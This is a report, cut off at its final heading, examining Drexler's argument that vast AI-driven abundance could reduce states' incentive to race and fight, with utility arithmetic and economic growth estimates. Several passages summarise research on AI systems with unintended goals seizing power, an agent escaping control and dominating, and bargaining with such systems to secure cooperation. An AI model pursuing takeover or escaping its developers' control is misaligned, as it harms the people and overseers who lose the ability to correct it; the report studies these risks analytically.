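# Paretotopian abundance: could shared gains from advanced AI reduce the incentive to race and fight?

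## What is the Paretotopian argument?

The Paretotopian argument is that advanced AI could give rival states and other powerful parties less reason to fight. It comes from Eric Drexler, an American engineer best known for his early writing on nanotechnology, who later worked on AI at the University of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. If AI made the world, say, a thousand times richer, a party with a decent share of the new wealth would already have most of what wealth can give it. Fighting for the rest would add little and might lose it everything, so it would be sensible to settle for a share that the others can accept.

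The name combines "utopia" with the name of the Italian economist Vilfredo Pareto. Economists call a change that helps somebody and hurts nobody a Pareto improvement. Drexler uses "Paretotopian" to describe a reachable future that almost everyone today would strongly prefer to the present. He means "almost everyone" fairly literally. In *Paretotopian Goal Alignment*, a talk at an effective altruism conference in London, Drexler (2018) asked for policies that the US military, the Chinese Communist Party and billionaires could all accept, and that would also make the rural poor well off.

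The argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. AI could expand total resources enormously, and could do so within the period that decision-makers plan for.
2. Extra resources count for less and less. A second fortune changes a life less than the first one did.
3. An attempt to grab most of the gains invites opposition, and the conflict that follows could destroy the gains, or the party that reached for them.
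4. So each party does best by aiming for a division that the others regard as reasonably fair.

The argument needs both premises 2 and 3. If taking everything adds only a little value, a party that is certain of winning will still do it. If taking everything is merely dangerous, the argument reduces to ordinary deterrence, which has not prevented every war. Together, the premises imply that a party would be taking a large risk for a small gain. Drexler says in the talk that "greed brings risk", and concludes that trying to take everything has negative value once a party accounts for that risk. How small the gain is depends on the assumptions that every doubling of resources adds the same amount of value and that the parties face one big jump in wealth. Drexler explains the second condition in a 2024 article that is also titled *Paretotopian Goal Alignment*.

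### The games behind the argument

Drexler starts from the zero-sum game, in which one side's gain is exactly the other side's loss. Two farmers dividing a fixed field are playing one, since each acre one farmer gets is an acre the other does not. If abundance made the field a thousand times larger, dividing it would still be zero-sum, but Drexler claims the division would matter less because both farmers could end up far better off than they began.

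A Pareto improvement is a change that leaves at least one party better off and none worse off. Suppose two parties each hold half of one unit of resources and the total grows by 50 per cent, to 1.5 units. If the first party takes 90 per cent of the new total, the second drops from 0.5 to 0.15, so this is no Pareto improvement. Now let the total grow to 1,000 units. The same 90 per cent grab leaves the second party with 100 units, two hundred times what it had. (These figures are illustrations, but the comparison is Drexler's own.)

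The strict definition of a Pareto improvement allows grossly unequal outcomes, though. If the first party takes all the growth and holds 999.5 units, the second still has its 0.5 and is no worse off. That counts as a Pareto improvement, but it isn't Paretotopian, because Drexler's term also requires large gains for nearly everyone, and therefore some agreement about shares.

Two more games describe the choice between racing and holding back. Take two rival states, each deciding whether to rush a powerful AI system into use before testing it properly. In a prisoners' dilemma each state does better by rushing whatever the other does, although both prefer mutual restraint to a mutual rush. In an assurance game, also called a stag hunt, restraint is best if the other side shows restraint and rushing is best if the other side rushes. Here is how one state might rank the four outcomes in each game,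 with 4 as the best:

| Outcome for one state | Prisoners' dilemma | Assurance game |
|---|---|---|
| Both hold back | 3 | 4 |
| It rushes, the rival holds back | 4 | 3 |
| Both rush | 2 | 2 |
| It holds back, the rival rushes | 1 | 1 |

The two games differ only in the top two rows. One can therefore read the Paretotopian argument as a claim that vast abundance swaps those rows, so that sharing becomes better than winning alone and a prisoners' dilemma becomes an assurance game.

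That would be a real improvement but not enough, because in an assurance game two frightened states can still both rush, each acting reasonably given what it expects of the other. If we treat the ranks in the table as payoffs, holding back is the better choice only for a state that thinks its rival is more likely than not to do the same. The worst outcome for a state, in the bottom row, is still to hold back while its rival goes ahead.

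### AI as services

The first premise is based on Drexler's picture of AI. *Reframing Superintelligence* (Drexler, 2019) describes AI systems as providers of services, each performing a bounded task with bounded resources and in bounded time. Much of the older writing on superintelligence instead imagined a single machine with goals of its own, improving itself until it outclassed everyone, which Drexler thinks gets the technology wrong.

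Drexler's favourite example is translation. In *Reframing Superintelligence* (Drexler, 2018), a talk that shares the report's title, he pointed out that a superhuman translation system might need to know history, chemistry and a good deal about human motives. It would still only turn one string of text into another, and it would have no plans.

Generality comes from the range of services. AI research is itself a collection of tasks, so AI can automate it too, and the technology then improves faster and faster without any one system rewriting itself. Once the services include developing new services, they can eventually cover any task. Drexler calls this "comprehensive AI services". It includes agents, meaning systems that plan and act towards goals, as products that people order for particular jobs, such as self-driving cars.

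The important consequence for the Paretotopian argument is that AI becomes a resource people can steer. Many parties can draw on a pool of AI capabilities at once, and they must then decide what to do with it and with each other. If AI were instead a single entity that wins, states would have nothing to divide and no reason to bargain. The 2019 report contrasts Drexler's "supercapabilities" with the "superpowers" described by the philosopher Nick Bostrom. Superpowers are abilities so far beyond those of the rest of civilisation combined that only one agent can have a given one at a time. Supercapabilities are enormous by present standards, but any number of parties can have them at the same time.

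The argument depends partly on this picture. Suppose the abundance came instead from general agents, systems that pursue open-ended goals across every kind of task. The first premise would still hold, since a thousandfold expansion is just as large whatever produces it. The second would hold for humans but perhaps not for the agents, because a system built to accumulate without limit could value the last unit as highly as the first. The third would hold only if several parties had agents of similar strength, because a system far ahead of everything else would face little opposition. Drexler's conclusion therefore largely stands if rival states each keep firm control of a comparable agent. It is useless if one agent escapes control and dominates, because human bargaining can no longer satisfy the party that matters.

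Drexler acknowledges in the report that, even in the services picture, AI applied to AI research could put the first contender in a race far ahead of the second. Steep progress driven by proprietary tools could concentrate the strongest capabilities in one leader. If AI is treated as a resource, AI itself is not a contender, but one human organisation could still win the contest for power.

### How the argument developed

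The 2018 talk contained all the main parts of the argument: the expansion, the declining value of extra wealth, and the risk in greed. Drexler also said that AI could end poverty without changing anyone's rank. Billionaires would stay at the top and build starships, while the global poor would stay at the bottom and have orbital spacecraft. He told the audience he was serious. He thought oppression was a harder problem than poverty, since people object to the wealth and security of others largely because those who have them tend to use them at other people's expense. Much of the rest of the talk was about how to bring such ideas into respectable policy debate before events made that debate unavoidable.

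People usually cite the 2019 report for Drexler's view of AI, but none of its forty sections is devoted to the Paretotopian argument. The closest is Section 32, on keeping the world stable once superintelligent systems exist. There Drexler raises the possibility that the interests of "powerful, risk-averse actors" might align well enough to produce widely approved outcomes. This is close to the argument's conclusion, but it leaves out the thousandfold expansion that is supposed to lead there. He also warns that anyone who tried to take control of the world would struggle to avoid provoking pre-emptive opposition, which is premise 3.

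Drexler gave the fullest statement of the argument in August 2024, in *Paretotopian Goal Alignment*, an article on his Substack. He works through the zero-sum case, then growth of 50 per cent, then growth by a factor of 1,000. He adds that some desires have a natural limit, so the value of extra resources may fall faster than his model assumes, and that one person can use many valuable things, such as software and designs, without leaving less for others. He is also more careful than in the talk about the model's limits, and grants that a simple formula for the value of money misdescribes how people feel about very large sums.

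In 2025 the emphasis moved to arms races. Drexler's Substack, *AI Prospects*, lists two essays from that May. In *Don't Bet the Future on Winning an AI Arms Race* (8 May), he argues that uncertainty about AI is built into the field and will last. Experts disagree even about what present systems can do, and some research is secret. A bid for dominance is therefore a gamble made with poor information. This is a second reason to accept premise 3, because the bid looks bad even before anyone organises against it. But I don't think uncertainty only helps cooperation, because a government that cannot see what its rival is building may well decide to build faster.

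The companion essay of 22 May, *Coercive Cooperation*, accepts strategic pressure if the aim is to push an adversary past the obstacles to a deal that benefits both sides, not to extract concessions. The adversary would probably struggle to tell which aim the pressure served.

*Framework for a Hypercapable World*, Drexler's later retrospective on two years and twenty-seven articles, makes a more modest claim about abundance. Prospects of vast wealth cannot end competition, he writes, but they can weaken the incentive to gamble with one's existence. He also separates the role of abundance from that of other measures more sharply than before: "Radical abundance addresses motivation; it doesn't address security."

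### What Drexler leaves open

Critics could easily object that plenty does not bring peace by itself, but Drexler already agrees. In the 2024 article he calls competition for resources only one cause of conflict. He thinks that war began as a struggle over land, but that religion, ethnicity, grievance and fear have since become causes in their own right, and that the effects of the old struggle would persist even if competition for resources vanished.

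Drexler also acknowledges that abundance may not resolve conflicts over status. Great wealth might soften the rivalry over who has more, since everyone could live well even if fortunes were unequal, but the value that some people place on power over others "remains problematic". On security, *Paretotopian Goal Alignment* states that defensive stability, a condition in which no party can profitably attack another, is possible even between parties with very unequal resources. It does not give the reasoning for this conclusion, which Drexler says is beyond the article's scope and needs further work. That omission is reasonable in a short essay, but the conclusion matters a great deal to the argument, because a state that feels unsafe will see its rival's new wealth as a means to build weapons.

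In *Leviathan* (1651), the English philosopher Thomas Hobbes argued that people attack one another mainly for three reasons, which are gain, safety and reputation. His list helps to sort out which objections matter.

Drexler's argument applies most directly to gain. The disputes here are about how large the expansion would be, how quickly it would come, and who would get what. A bad answer to any of these questions weakens the argument, but having more to share at least helps with all of them.

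Abundance would not remove the safety motive for conflict. Hobbes thought that people who distrust each other have good reason to strike first, even if they want nothing their neighbour owns. They would still have that reason after a thousandfold increase in resources, which would also make it possible to build a great many weapons. The fear that a partner will grow strong and then break its promises is also a concern about safety. Reputation is the most difficult of the three motives for the Paretotopian argument to address. Hobbes observed that men will fight over "a word, a smile, a different opinion", and two rivals cannot both come first, however much is produced. The objections from safety and reputation are the most worrying because they would stand even if Drexler were right about everything AI could produce.

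## Why would a sure share of vast gains beat a gamble on nearly all of them?

Whether a sure share is better depends on how quickly extra resources lose value as a party gains more. Economists call the value of an outcome to a party its utility. They compare gambles by multiplying the utility of each possible outcome by its probability and adding the results. They call Drexler's premise that extra resources count for less and less diminishing marginal utility.

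Drexler assumes that every doubling adds the same amount of value, which is a simple version of this known as logarithmic utility. In natural logs, that amount is 0.69, whether the doubling starts from one unit or a million.

Risk aversion, meaning a preference for a sure amount over a gamble with the same average payoff, follows directly. A coin toss that pays either $50,000 or $150,000 pays $100,000 on average, but somebody with logarithmic utility and no other money would rather have any sure sum above about $86,600, even if gambling doesn't make them nervous. Mikaelson, Adragna and colleagues (2026) point out in *Benchmarking AI risk behaviors*, a study of how language models choose between gambles, that people may take the sure thing because they dislike risk or because they have little use for the extra money. Drexler's argument needs only the second reason, though anyone who also dislikes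 risk has more reason to agree with him.

### The arithmetic

Suppose two parties hold 0.5 units each, and the total then grows from 1 to *k*. (The figures here and below are illustrations built on Drexler's example.) An equal split multiplies each party's holdings by *k*, which is worth ln *k*. A party that takes 90 per cent multiplies its holdings by 1.8*k*, which is worth ln *k* + ln 1.8.

Greed therefore adds ln 1.8, or 0.59, however large the expansion, but the shared gain grows with the total. When the total grows by half, the shared gain is 0.41 and greed adds 145 per cent to it. When the total grows tenfold, the shared gain is 2.30 and greed adds 26 per cent. When it grows a thousandfold, the shared gain is 6.91 and greed adds 9 per cent.

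Now add some risk. Suppose that a party whose grab fails ends up with what it has today and misses the whole expansion. With logarithmic utility, the grab breaks even when its chance of success is ln *k* / (ln *k* + ln 1.8). Here are the break-even chances for three kinds of preference:

| Growth in the total | Linear utility | Logarithmic utility | More sharply curved utility |
|---|---|---|---|
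| 1.5 times | 29% | 41% | 53% |
| 10 times | 53% | 80% | 95% |
| 1,000 times | 56% | 92% | 99.96% |

Under linear utility, every unit counts the same. The last column uses −1/*x*, where *x* is the party's holdings, so each doubling is worth half as much as the previous one.

The middle column puts numbers on Drexler's argument. At a thousandfold expansion, a government would have to be more than 92 per cent sure of winning before it tried for nearly everything, and few governments planning something so novel could honestly claim that. In the linear column, the break-even chance of winning never rises above 56 per cent, however rich the world becomes, so abundance without diminishing marginal utility would do little to discourage a party that thought it was likely to win.

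The smallest share that a party with logarithmic utility would accept falls sharply as the total grows. If such a party thinks it has an even chance of taking 90 per cent, it will hold out for 55 per cent when the total grows by half. If its rival is equally confident, no division can satisfy them both. When the total grows a thousandfold, each would settle for about 2 per cent, which leaves a wide range of possible deals. A party with linear utility and the same even chance would still want 45 per cent at that scale.

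### What a failed grab costs

The 92 per cent figure depends on the assumption that the loser gets none of the expansion. If the loser instead gets 10 per cent of the enlarged total, the break-even chance with logarithmic utility is 73 per cent for every value of *k*. Growth cancels out because it multiplies the winner's share, the loser's share and the fair share by the same factor.

This seriously limits the argument. Under logarithmic utility, abundance discourages a grab only if the grabber risks losing the abundance. A war that wrecked power stations and chip factories would carry that risk, but a technological race in which second place also brings great wealth might not. In that case, a larger total doesn't make the gamble less attractive.

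A party whose grab fails could lose some of what it has today as well as its share of the expansion. The logarithm falls without limit as holdings approach zero, so near-total loss is catastrophic in this model. If failure leaves a party with 1 per cent of what it has today, the break-even chance of success at a thousandfold expansion rises to 95 per cent. If failure leaves it with nothing, the grab is worthwhile only if success is certain.

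However, restraint can also end in ruin, because a rival might break the deal and attack. If such a betrayal also left the state with 1 per cent of today's holdings, it would lose 11.5 on the log scale compared with a fair share of the expansion. That is about twenty times what it could gain by taking 90 per cent instead of 50. A difference of five percentage points in the risk of ruin therefore matters about as much as the difference between those shares.

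If the state thinks the deal has a one-in-five chance of ending in ruin, its break-even chance for a grab drops from 95 per cent to 76. If it thinks ruin is as likely as not, the figure is 48 per cent. At that point the state is mostly choosing whichever course seems more likely to leave it standing, and the size of its share hardly comes into it. (A state that expects to grow weaker while it waits may find restraint more dangerous still.)

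*Risk-Averse AIs* (2026), a paper from Forethought, which researches the transition to advanced AI, contains a more extreme version of this result. It concerns AI systems with goals that their developers did not intend, and proposes training them to have utility that levels off at a ceiling, so that beyond a certain point more resources add almost nothing. In its main example, the AI has a 50 per cent chance of successfully seizing everything and puts a 51 per cent chance on humans paying what they promise. An offer of about $394 is enough to make it cooperate. If its confidence in being paid fell below 50 per cent, no offer would be enough, however large.

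Drexler's argument needs parties to have strongly diminishing utility, which weakens greed and makes them easy to satisfy with a share of the gains. But the same preferences make them hard to reassure, because they become intensely sensitive to any doubt about their safety.

### One decision or many

With logarithmic utility, the value of a gain depends only on the proportion by which it increases a party's holdings. Once the expansion is over and each party holds 500 units, moving from 50 to 90 per cent of the total adds 0.59 to a party's utility, the same as it does today. If losing a fight for that larger share would halve the party's holdings, the fight breaks even at a 54 per cent chance of success, both today and after the expansion. In this model, abundance therefore makes parties more cautious about fighting only when they decide before the expansion, with all of its gains in view.

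The same problem arises if the expansion comes gradually. Ten doublings multiply the total by 1,024. If the parties quarrel over each doubling as it arrives, and a party whose grab fails loses only that doubling, the break-even chance is 54 per cent every time instead of 92. A party that looked further ahead would have a reason for caution, because it could lose the later doublings too after an early defeat, but it would also see that an early victory could help it win the next round.

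Drexler recognises the difficulty in a footnote to his 2024 article *Paretotopian Goal Alignment*. He imagines someone with $100,000 a year to spend. In one scenario, the choice is between staying at $100,000 and going up to $200,000. In the other, it is between $100 million and $200 million. Logarithmic utility gives both doublings the same value, but most people would care far more about the first. Drexler concludes that how much people value an outcome depends on their situation when they judge it. He says his argument requires "in effect a single-step decision" about a large expansion.

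He is right about the requirement, but the example has two possible explanations. One is that people's preferences are more sharply curved than a logarithm. With the −1/*x* function, doubling $100 million is worth a thousandth as much as doubling $100,000, and that remains true for someone who already has $100 million. In that case the calm would last. The other explanation, which is Drexler's, is that people judge gains from their present position. Someone used to $100 million may then want the next $100 million about as much as people on $100,000 now want their second, in which case the old quarrel would return.

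On Drexler's own reading, therefore, the footnote strengthens the case for making a deal before the expansion, but not for expecting the deal to last afterwards. The parties would have to bind themselves while they were still poor enough for the promised gains to seem large.

Governments also probably won't face a single large decision, since they mostly decide on one budget, weapons programme or export rule at a time. Drexler's 2018 talk, also called *Paretotopian Goal Alignment*, describes what might force a larger decision. Experts would draft agreements in advance, and governments would turn to them after "a hard shove from reality" had discredited their existing plans. That could happen if AI progress were sudden and obvious enough. If it were merely fast, governments could easily keep making small decisions until the expansion was well under way.

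### Who values resources this way?

For individuals, the evidence on risk aversion is fairly favorable to Drexler's argument. Economists measure how curved someone's utility is with a coefficient of relative risk aversion, which is 0 for linear utility, 1 for logarithmic utility and 2 for the −1/*x* function. *Relative Risk Aversion* (Elminejad, Havranek and Irsova, 2025) collects 1,021 estimates of this coefficient from 92 studies. The studies infer it from how people's spending moves with the returns on their savings, and account separately for people's willingness to shift spending from one year to another.

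Published estimates of relative risk aversion tend to be too high because high values are more likely to be published. After correcting for this, Elminejad and colleagues find a mean of 1 in economics and between 2 and 7 in finance. Drexler assumes logarithmic utility, which corresponds to a value of 1, the low end of these estimates. He could have assumed more risk aversion and obtained a stronger result. But the estimates come from ordinary changes in spending and wealth, not from choices between having 1,000 times as much as before and having 1,800 times as much.

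Experiments also suggest that people judge outcomes as gains or losses from some reference point, rather than by their total resources, and feel losses more strongly than equal gains. The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky described this pattern in prospect theory. A 2024 Healthcare Economist blog post, *Kahneman and Tversky’s Prospect Theory posit that individuals have loss aversion*, reports a meta-analysis in which losses count on average 1.955 times as much as gains. People also tend to take risks when every safe option looks like a loss.

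The reference point could make a large difference to Drexler's example. Suppose the total grows a thousandfold, losses count 1.955 times as much as gains, and the value of money follows the curve Tversky and Kahneman estimated in 1992, with an exponent of 0.88. This leaves out the way people misjudge probabilities. A leader who measures from today's holdings would gamble on getting 90 per cent of the total if the chance of success were above 60 per cent. One who already thinks of the equal share as the country's own would need a chance of about 70 per cent, because failure would mean losing that share. A leader who has come to expect dominance would see the equal share as a painful loss and gamble at anything above 51 per cent.

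Those percentages are all well below 92 because the curve is nearly straight. Tversky and Kahneman fitted it to small gambles, so the numbers aren't forecasts for world politics, but their order is useful. A fair share looks most worth protecting to a party that already regards it as its own, and least attractive to one that has been promising its people victory.

It is also unclear how far this reasoning carries over from individuals to states. People within a state bear different parts of the risk, and those who choose the gamble are often not those who would suffer if it failed. The same uncertainty applies to companies, whose shareholders can spread their money across several competitors.

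A leader's personal stakes can reverse the calculation. If a ruler would lose his position under a fair compromise, and would lose no more than that if he gambled and failed, any chance of success is enough to make the gamble worthwhile for him, though his country may need a 92 per cent chance. Political scientists call this gambling for resurrection. In *War and Punishment* (2000), Hein Goemans argued that it helps to explain why Germany's rulers wanted more from the First World War as their prospects got worse. Even a moderate defeat threatened them with revolution at home, so they had little reason to prefer it to a heavy one. Shared abundance would reduce such leaders' incentive to gamble only if they could keep some of it after stepping down, or at least keep their lives and liberty.

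### Aims that can always use more

For some aims, the last unit of resources is as useful as the first. A government that wants its citizens healthy and well housed will eventually run out of useful things to buy, but a movement that wants as many happy lives as possible, or as many followers of its own faith, can always use more. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025) gives selfish examples too, such as someone who wants 2,000 years of bliss twice as much as 1,000, and someone who wants to own ever more galaxies as collector's items.

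Parties with such aims can still make deals. In the linear column of the table, a party with less than a 56 per cent chance of success should accept half of the thousandfold total. But the share a party demands rises with its chance of success. One that expects to win three times out of four will want about two-thirds of the total, and making the total larger does not reduce that share.

Mixed aims are probably more common, and with them, greater abundance can eventually make a party more willing to gamble. Forethought argues that as people grow richer and satisfy their ordinary wants, they will put more of their extra resources into whichever aims have the most slowly diminishing returns, so a minor interest today could become the dominant one later. Suppose a party has logarithmic utility plus a small linear aim, and at today's wealth an extra unit of resources adds a hundredth as much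 value through the linear aim as through the logarithmic part. To break even on a grab, it needs a 41 per cent chance of success when the total grows by half. That threshold rises to about 82 per cent when the total grows fortyfold, then falls, reaching 66 per cent at a thousandfold.

There is some evidence that great wealth doesn't change people's aims much. Forethought estimates that the world's billionaires could spend about $800 billion a year without touching their capital, and that they give away around $50 billion, or 6 per cent. But that figure covers only philanthropy. It leaves out spending on companies or political influence, which may serve aims that have no natural limit.

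Logarithmic utility has no ceiling, which matters if the prize for winning outgrows the share on offer. Suppose a party can have a thousand times its present holdings for sure, but thinks the winner would eventually control a billion times as much as it holds now. Its break-even chance of winning falls to 33 per cent. With the −1/*x* function, which does have a ceiling, it would be 99.9 per cent even for an infinite prize. A reasonable share therefore has to be a share of everything the winner could end up controlling, including gains beyond the first thousandfold.

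AI systems' attitudes to risk also matter, because these systems may become parties to such bargains or governments may rely on them for advice. Mikaelson and colleagues offered language models a choice between a sure payment and an even chance of 20 tokens or nothing. On average, OpenAI's full-size GPT-4.1 valued the gamble at 7.57 tokens and GPT-5.6 valued it at 9.49, which the researchers count as risk-neutral. Many of the newest models treated the quantity of a good as its value, which amounts to linear utility, but Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 was more cautious. The researchers acknowledge that choices over a few tokens may not predict what any of these models would do with real power. Still, an adviser with linear utility would tell a government to gamble at odds that are unacceptable in Drexler's model.

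Developers may be able to change this. *Risk-Averse AIs* recommends training AI systems to value extra resources less the more they already have. *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents* (2026) reports some success with models of 9 to 31 billion parameters, including in situations unlike those in their training, but leaves open whether the resulting preferences are coherent enough for anyone to secure the models' cooperation by offering them resources. Redwood Research's *The case for satiating cheaply-satisfied AI preferences*, from March 2026, starts from the preferences an AI already has. It argues that if an AI has unintended wants that take little to satisfy, refusing them can needlessly turn a cooperative system into an opponent. This is close to Drexler's reasoning about states, except that developers have some chance of choosing what the other party wants.

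## How large could the gains be, and how soon?

This report has so far assumed a thousandfold expansion, as Drexler does. In *Framework for a Hypercapable World* he asks what rivals should do if the total could grow that much, but he gives no growth rate or date. The argument works only if the gains come fairly soon, because a government that plans twenty years ahead won't give up much now for wealth that arrives in two centuries. A slow expansion would also present governments with a long series of small decisions, and abundance does little to discourage them from trying to seize a larger share in each one.

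This is how many years an economy takes to grow by various factors:

| Growth per year | Threefold | Tenfold | Thousandfold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 55 | 116 | 349 |
| 3.5% | 32 | 67 | 201 |
| 10% | 12 | 24 | 72 |
| 30% | 4 | 9 | 26 |
| 100% (output doubles yearly) | 1.6 | 3.3 | 10 |

World output has lately grown by about 3 per cent a year. To rise a thousandfold within the careers of today's junior officials, it would have to grow by roughly 30 per cent a year for 26 years. China's catch-up growth, among the fastest on record, was around 10 per cent a year, with single years near 15, according to *Explosive growth from AI automation* (Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023).

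### How AI could speed up growth

Human labour is the one big input that an economy can't expand quickly. A firm can build a second factory in a year or two, but nobody can raise and train a second workforce that fast. If AI could do most jobs, a company could add workers by copying software and buying the chips and electricity to run it. Some of the extra output would pay for more chips and machines.

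Erdil and Besiroglu roughly estimate how much investment this loop would need to produce "explosive" growth, which they define as more than 30 per cent a year. They estimate that hardware matching the processing of a human brain cost about $15,000 per worker at 2023 prices. At that price, the economy would have to invest about a fifth of its output, which Western countries have done before. But estimates of the brain's processing vary widely, and if it were ten times greater than they assume, the economy would have to invest all of its output. Falling hardware prices would reduce the required share over time.

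Copied workers could also do research. Better technology makes every worker and machine more productive, including those that make chips, so growth could keep accelerating even though new ideas get harder to find. Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) estimates that human research effort grows by about 4 per cent a year, while the effort AI can supply grows about 25-fold a year. Fitting a century of technological progress into a decade would take roughly a 10,000-fold rise in research effort, allowing for slow experiments and scarce laboratory equipment. Forethought thinks such a decade is more likely than not once AI matches human researchers. Robots could then build factories that make more robots, which would extend the acceleration from research to physical production.

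### Why economists disagree

Charles Jones, an economist at Stanford, doubts that growth would speed up so quickly, because production depends on its "weak links". One failed seal destroyed the space shuttle Challenger, however good its other parts were. The elasticity of substitution measures how easily more of one task can make up for less of another. When this elasticity is below one, every task is essential, and even infinite output from some tasks leaves total output finite.

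*Past Automation and Future A.I.* (Jones and Tonetti, 2026), a preliminary paper, calculates that US GDP would rise by only 18 per cent if AI became infinitely productive at all the work people do with a computer. The calculation uses an elasticity of 0.3 and takes that work to be a third of the US economy.

That result assumes nothing else changes. If all the people and equipment freed by automation moved into the remaining two-thirds of the economy, the same formula would give a gain of nearly 80 per cent. The difference grows as automation spreads. With 95 per cent of tasks infinitely automated, output rises about 3.6 times if nobody moves and about 72 times if everybody does. The figures with movement are illustrative arithmetic that treats tasks as equally important. Erdil and Besiroglu assume full movement in a similar calculation, which partly explains how they can get a hundredfold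 jump from automating nine-tenths of tasks. The size of the gains therefore depends heavily on whether people whose work is automated can move into the remaining jobs, for example from accountancy to electrical work.

Jones and Tonetti also simulate growth over time, with AI automating research as well as production. If machines keep improving at their historical pace across private business, growth rises slowly to 2.5 per cent by 2075. If machines everywhere improve as fast as they have in the computer industry, growth passes 6 per cent by 2030 and approaches 10 per cent by 2040. In this faster scenario, income still grows only about three and a half times between 2020 and 2040. It then becomes infinite before 2060 unless some essential tasks always need people. That infinite result suggests that the model leaves out physical limits.

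Growth is much faster in *GATE* (2025), an economic model from Epoch AI, a research organisation that studies trends in AI. In the model, automation raises growth to between 2 and 20 times the usual 3 per cent. Potlogea and Ho (2025), in *AI and explosive growth redux*, report that growth can pass 20 per cent once AI has automated 30 per cent of tasks. With frictions including cautious investors and displaced workers who never find new tasks, growth is still 12 per cent when AI has automated 40 per cent of tasks.

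GATE's default elasticity is about 0.6, twice the figure that Jones and Tonetti use, so its bottlenecks are weaker. It also assumes that enough computing power can eventually automate any task, and that software can replace manual workers without anyone building robots. A commenter on the LessWrong post *On Not Feeling the AGI* says that GATE effectively has only one consumer product, so a product that stays hard to make can't hold the others back. But GATE also leaves out technical progress outside AI, which would make growth faster.

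GATE's default run projects 23 per cent growth in 2027, which Potlogea and Ho themselves call extremely unlikely. It also puts the optimal level of AI investment for 2025 at $25 trillion, about fifty times the entire $500 billion committed to Stargate, OpenAI's data-centre project. These figures are good reasons to distrust the model's dates, but its broader result, that partial automation can speed up growth a lot, may still hold.

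Jones and Tonetti's numbers are shaky too. They measured past automation by asking ChatGPT's Deep Research tool which tasks machines had taken over, a step they call "heroic". They estimate that machines in private business improve faster than people by at least 3.6 percentage points a year. If ChatGPT overstated the pace of automation twofold, that minimum drops to 0.1 percentage points.

The explosive growth that Erdil and Besiroglu set out to test could also fall far short of the thousandfold increase Drexler needs. Growth of 30 per cent a year for five years would count as explosive, but would leave an economy less than four times its original size. The technical paper, also called *GATE* (2025), notes that models based on accumulating workers and machines often predict that growth levels off after full automation.

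### Physical and political limits

Energy supplies could support a large economic expansion, but perhaps not a thousandfold one at today's efficiency. Erdil and Besiroglu estimate that the sunlight reaching Earth is about 1,000 times the energy people use, while *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* implies about 10,000 times. On the lower estimate, an economy 1,000 times larger would need nearly all of that sunlight if it used energy as efficiently as today's. Fusion would avoid the limit on sunlight but add heat. Forethought calculates that fusion producing half as much power as the sunlight falling on Earth would warm the planet by tens of degrees. By a rough extension of that calculation, using fusion to supply 1,000 times today's energy use might warm it by about ten degrees.

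Land is a tighter limit, because cities and other built-up areas already cover about 1.5 million of the Earth's 100 million square kilometres of habitable land and so could expand at most 67-fold. Common elements such as iron, aluminium and silicon are a less pressing limit. Greater efficiency could raise all these limits, and solar farms in space, if built, would raise the energy limit enormously.

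Drexler expects AI to get round many bottlenecks by breaking jobs into pieces that suit it, replacing whole processes, and bypassing slow organisations. For physical goods, he also hopes for atomically precise fabrication, which would build products by guiding individual molecules into place. He says a US National Academy of Sciences committee endorsed the physical principles in 2006. But the committee also wrote that nobody could yet reliably predict how well such systems would perform.

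Governments might slow AI-driven growth by limiting large training runs or keeping AI out of courts and hospitals. Erdil and Besiroglu think regulation is unlikely to prevent explosive growth, because the gains would be so tempting and because states that want military AI will coordinate badly. England banned the export of machinery and the emigration of skilled workers during the Industrial Revolution, but smugglers took both abroad. A successful agreement to slow AI development would be a problem for Drexler's argument, because it would also delay the abundance that was supposed to make the agreement attractive.

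### Which goods would become plentiful?

Information is the easiest thing to make abundant, because once someone has written a program, designed a machine or recorded a lesson, another copy costs almost nothing. AI would make the first copy cheap as well. Manufactured goods could also multiply, but only as fast as the robots, factories and power stations needed to make them.

AI could speed up some parts of medical care more than others. It could design drugs quickly, but a trial that has to follow patients for five years would still take that long. Jones and Tonetti write that people will probably keep doing some work for decades, such as helping a patient with dementia through a confused night.

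Some goods, such as seafront in Sydney and the top rank in any group, would stay scarce however fast the economy grew. Control of future energy is a more serious concern for states. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* warns that whoever leads in AI could claim minerals, power sites, and solar farms at sea or in space before others realise what they are worth. If energy limits later growth, whoever claims it early would control much of that growth, and rivals could fight over energy even while their citizens were getting richer.

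### What had happened by 2026

Measured growth has not accelerated in this way. In a May 2026 talk, *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, Jones (2026) noted that US income per person has grown by about 2 per cent a year for 150 years, through electricity, engines, semiconductors and the internet. Conversable Economist's *Growth Effects of AI Modest for a Decade or Two at Least* (2026) quotes Jones as saying that the computer on an ordinary desk now has about 100 million times the computing power of the best machines of the early 1970s. Productivity has risen far less, and although people bought far more computing as it became cheap, information technology still makes up less than 5 per cent of the US economy.

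Jones and Tonetti estimate that if US businesses had automated no further tasks after 1950, they would have lost 87 per cent of their productivity growth up to 2023. Because usual growth already depends on automation, AI has to automate tasks much faster than earlier machines did if it is to raise growth above that rate.

Direct measurements of generative AI show useful but ordinary gains. Erik Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond found that an AI assistant helped customer-support workers resolve about 15 per cent more problems an hour. Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard linked surveys of 25,000 Danish workers to official records and found average time savings of about 3 per cent, with no significant effect on earnings or hours. Both studies cover tools from 2024 or earlier, so they are poor evidence about the agents that companies use now.

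The rest is projection, and the projections differ widely. The economist Daron Acemoglu expected AI to add less than 0.1 percentage points a year to productivity growth over the following decade. Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel responded with an estimate of 0.7 points, which would make the economy about 7 per cent larger after ten years. Erdil and Besiroglu put the odds of widespread automation and explosive growth by 2100 at about even. In the blog post *Weak Links and Limits to Economic Growth* (2026), Bayesian Investor expects growth of at least 30 per cent by 2040, compared with 13 per cent in the fastest of Jones's newer simulations. Only the fastest growth in this range would make a thousandfold rise possible within a generation.

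### Who would receive the income?

Total output could grow enormously without making most people rich. Labour now earns about two-thirds of US income. In Jones and Tonetti's model, if machines take over every task, growth explodes and all income eventually goes to the owners of capital, but if some tasks always need people, growth ends up slow and almost all income goes to workers. So people who depend on wages have the weakest claim on the gains in the future that best fits Drexler's first premise.

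Workers could still end up better off. If output grew a thousandfold and labour's share fell to 1 per cent, total wages would be about fifteen times today's. But the share might fall to zero, and then people without property would depend on what governments or owners chose to give them. Jones notes that there would be an enormous amount to redistribute.

### If the gain is threefold or tenfold

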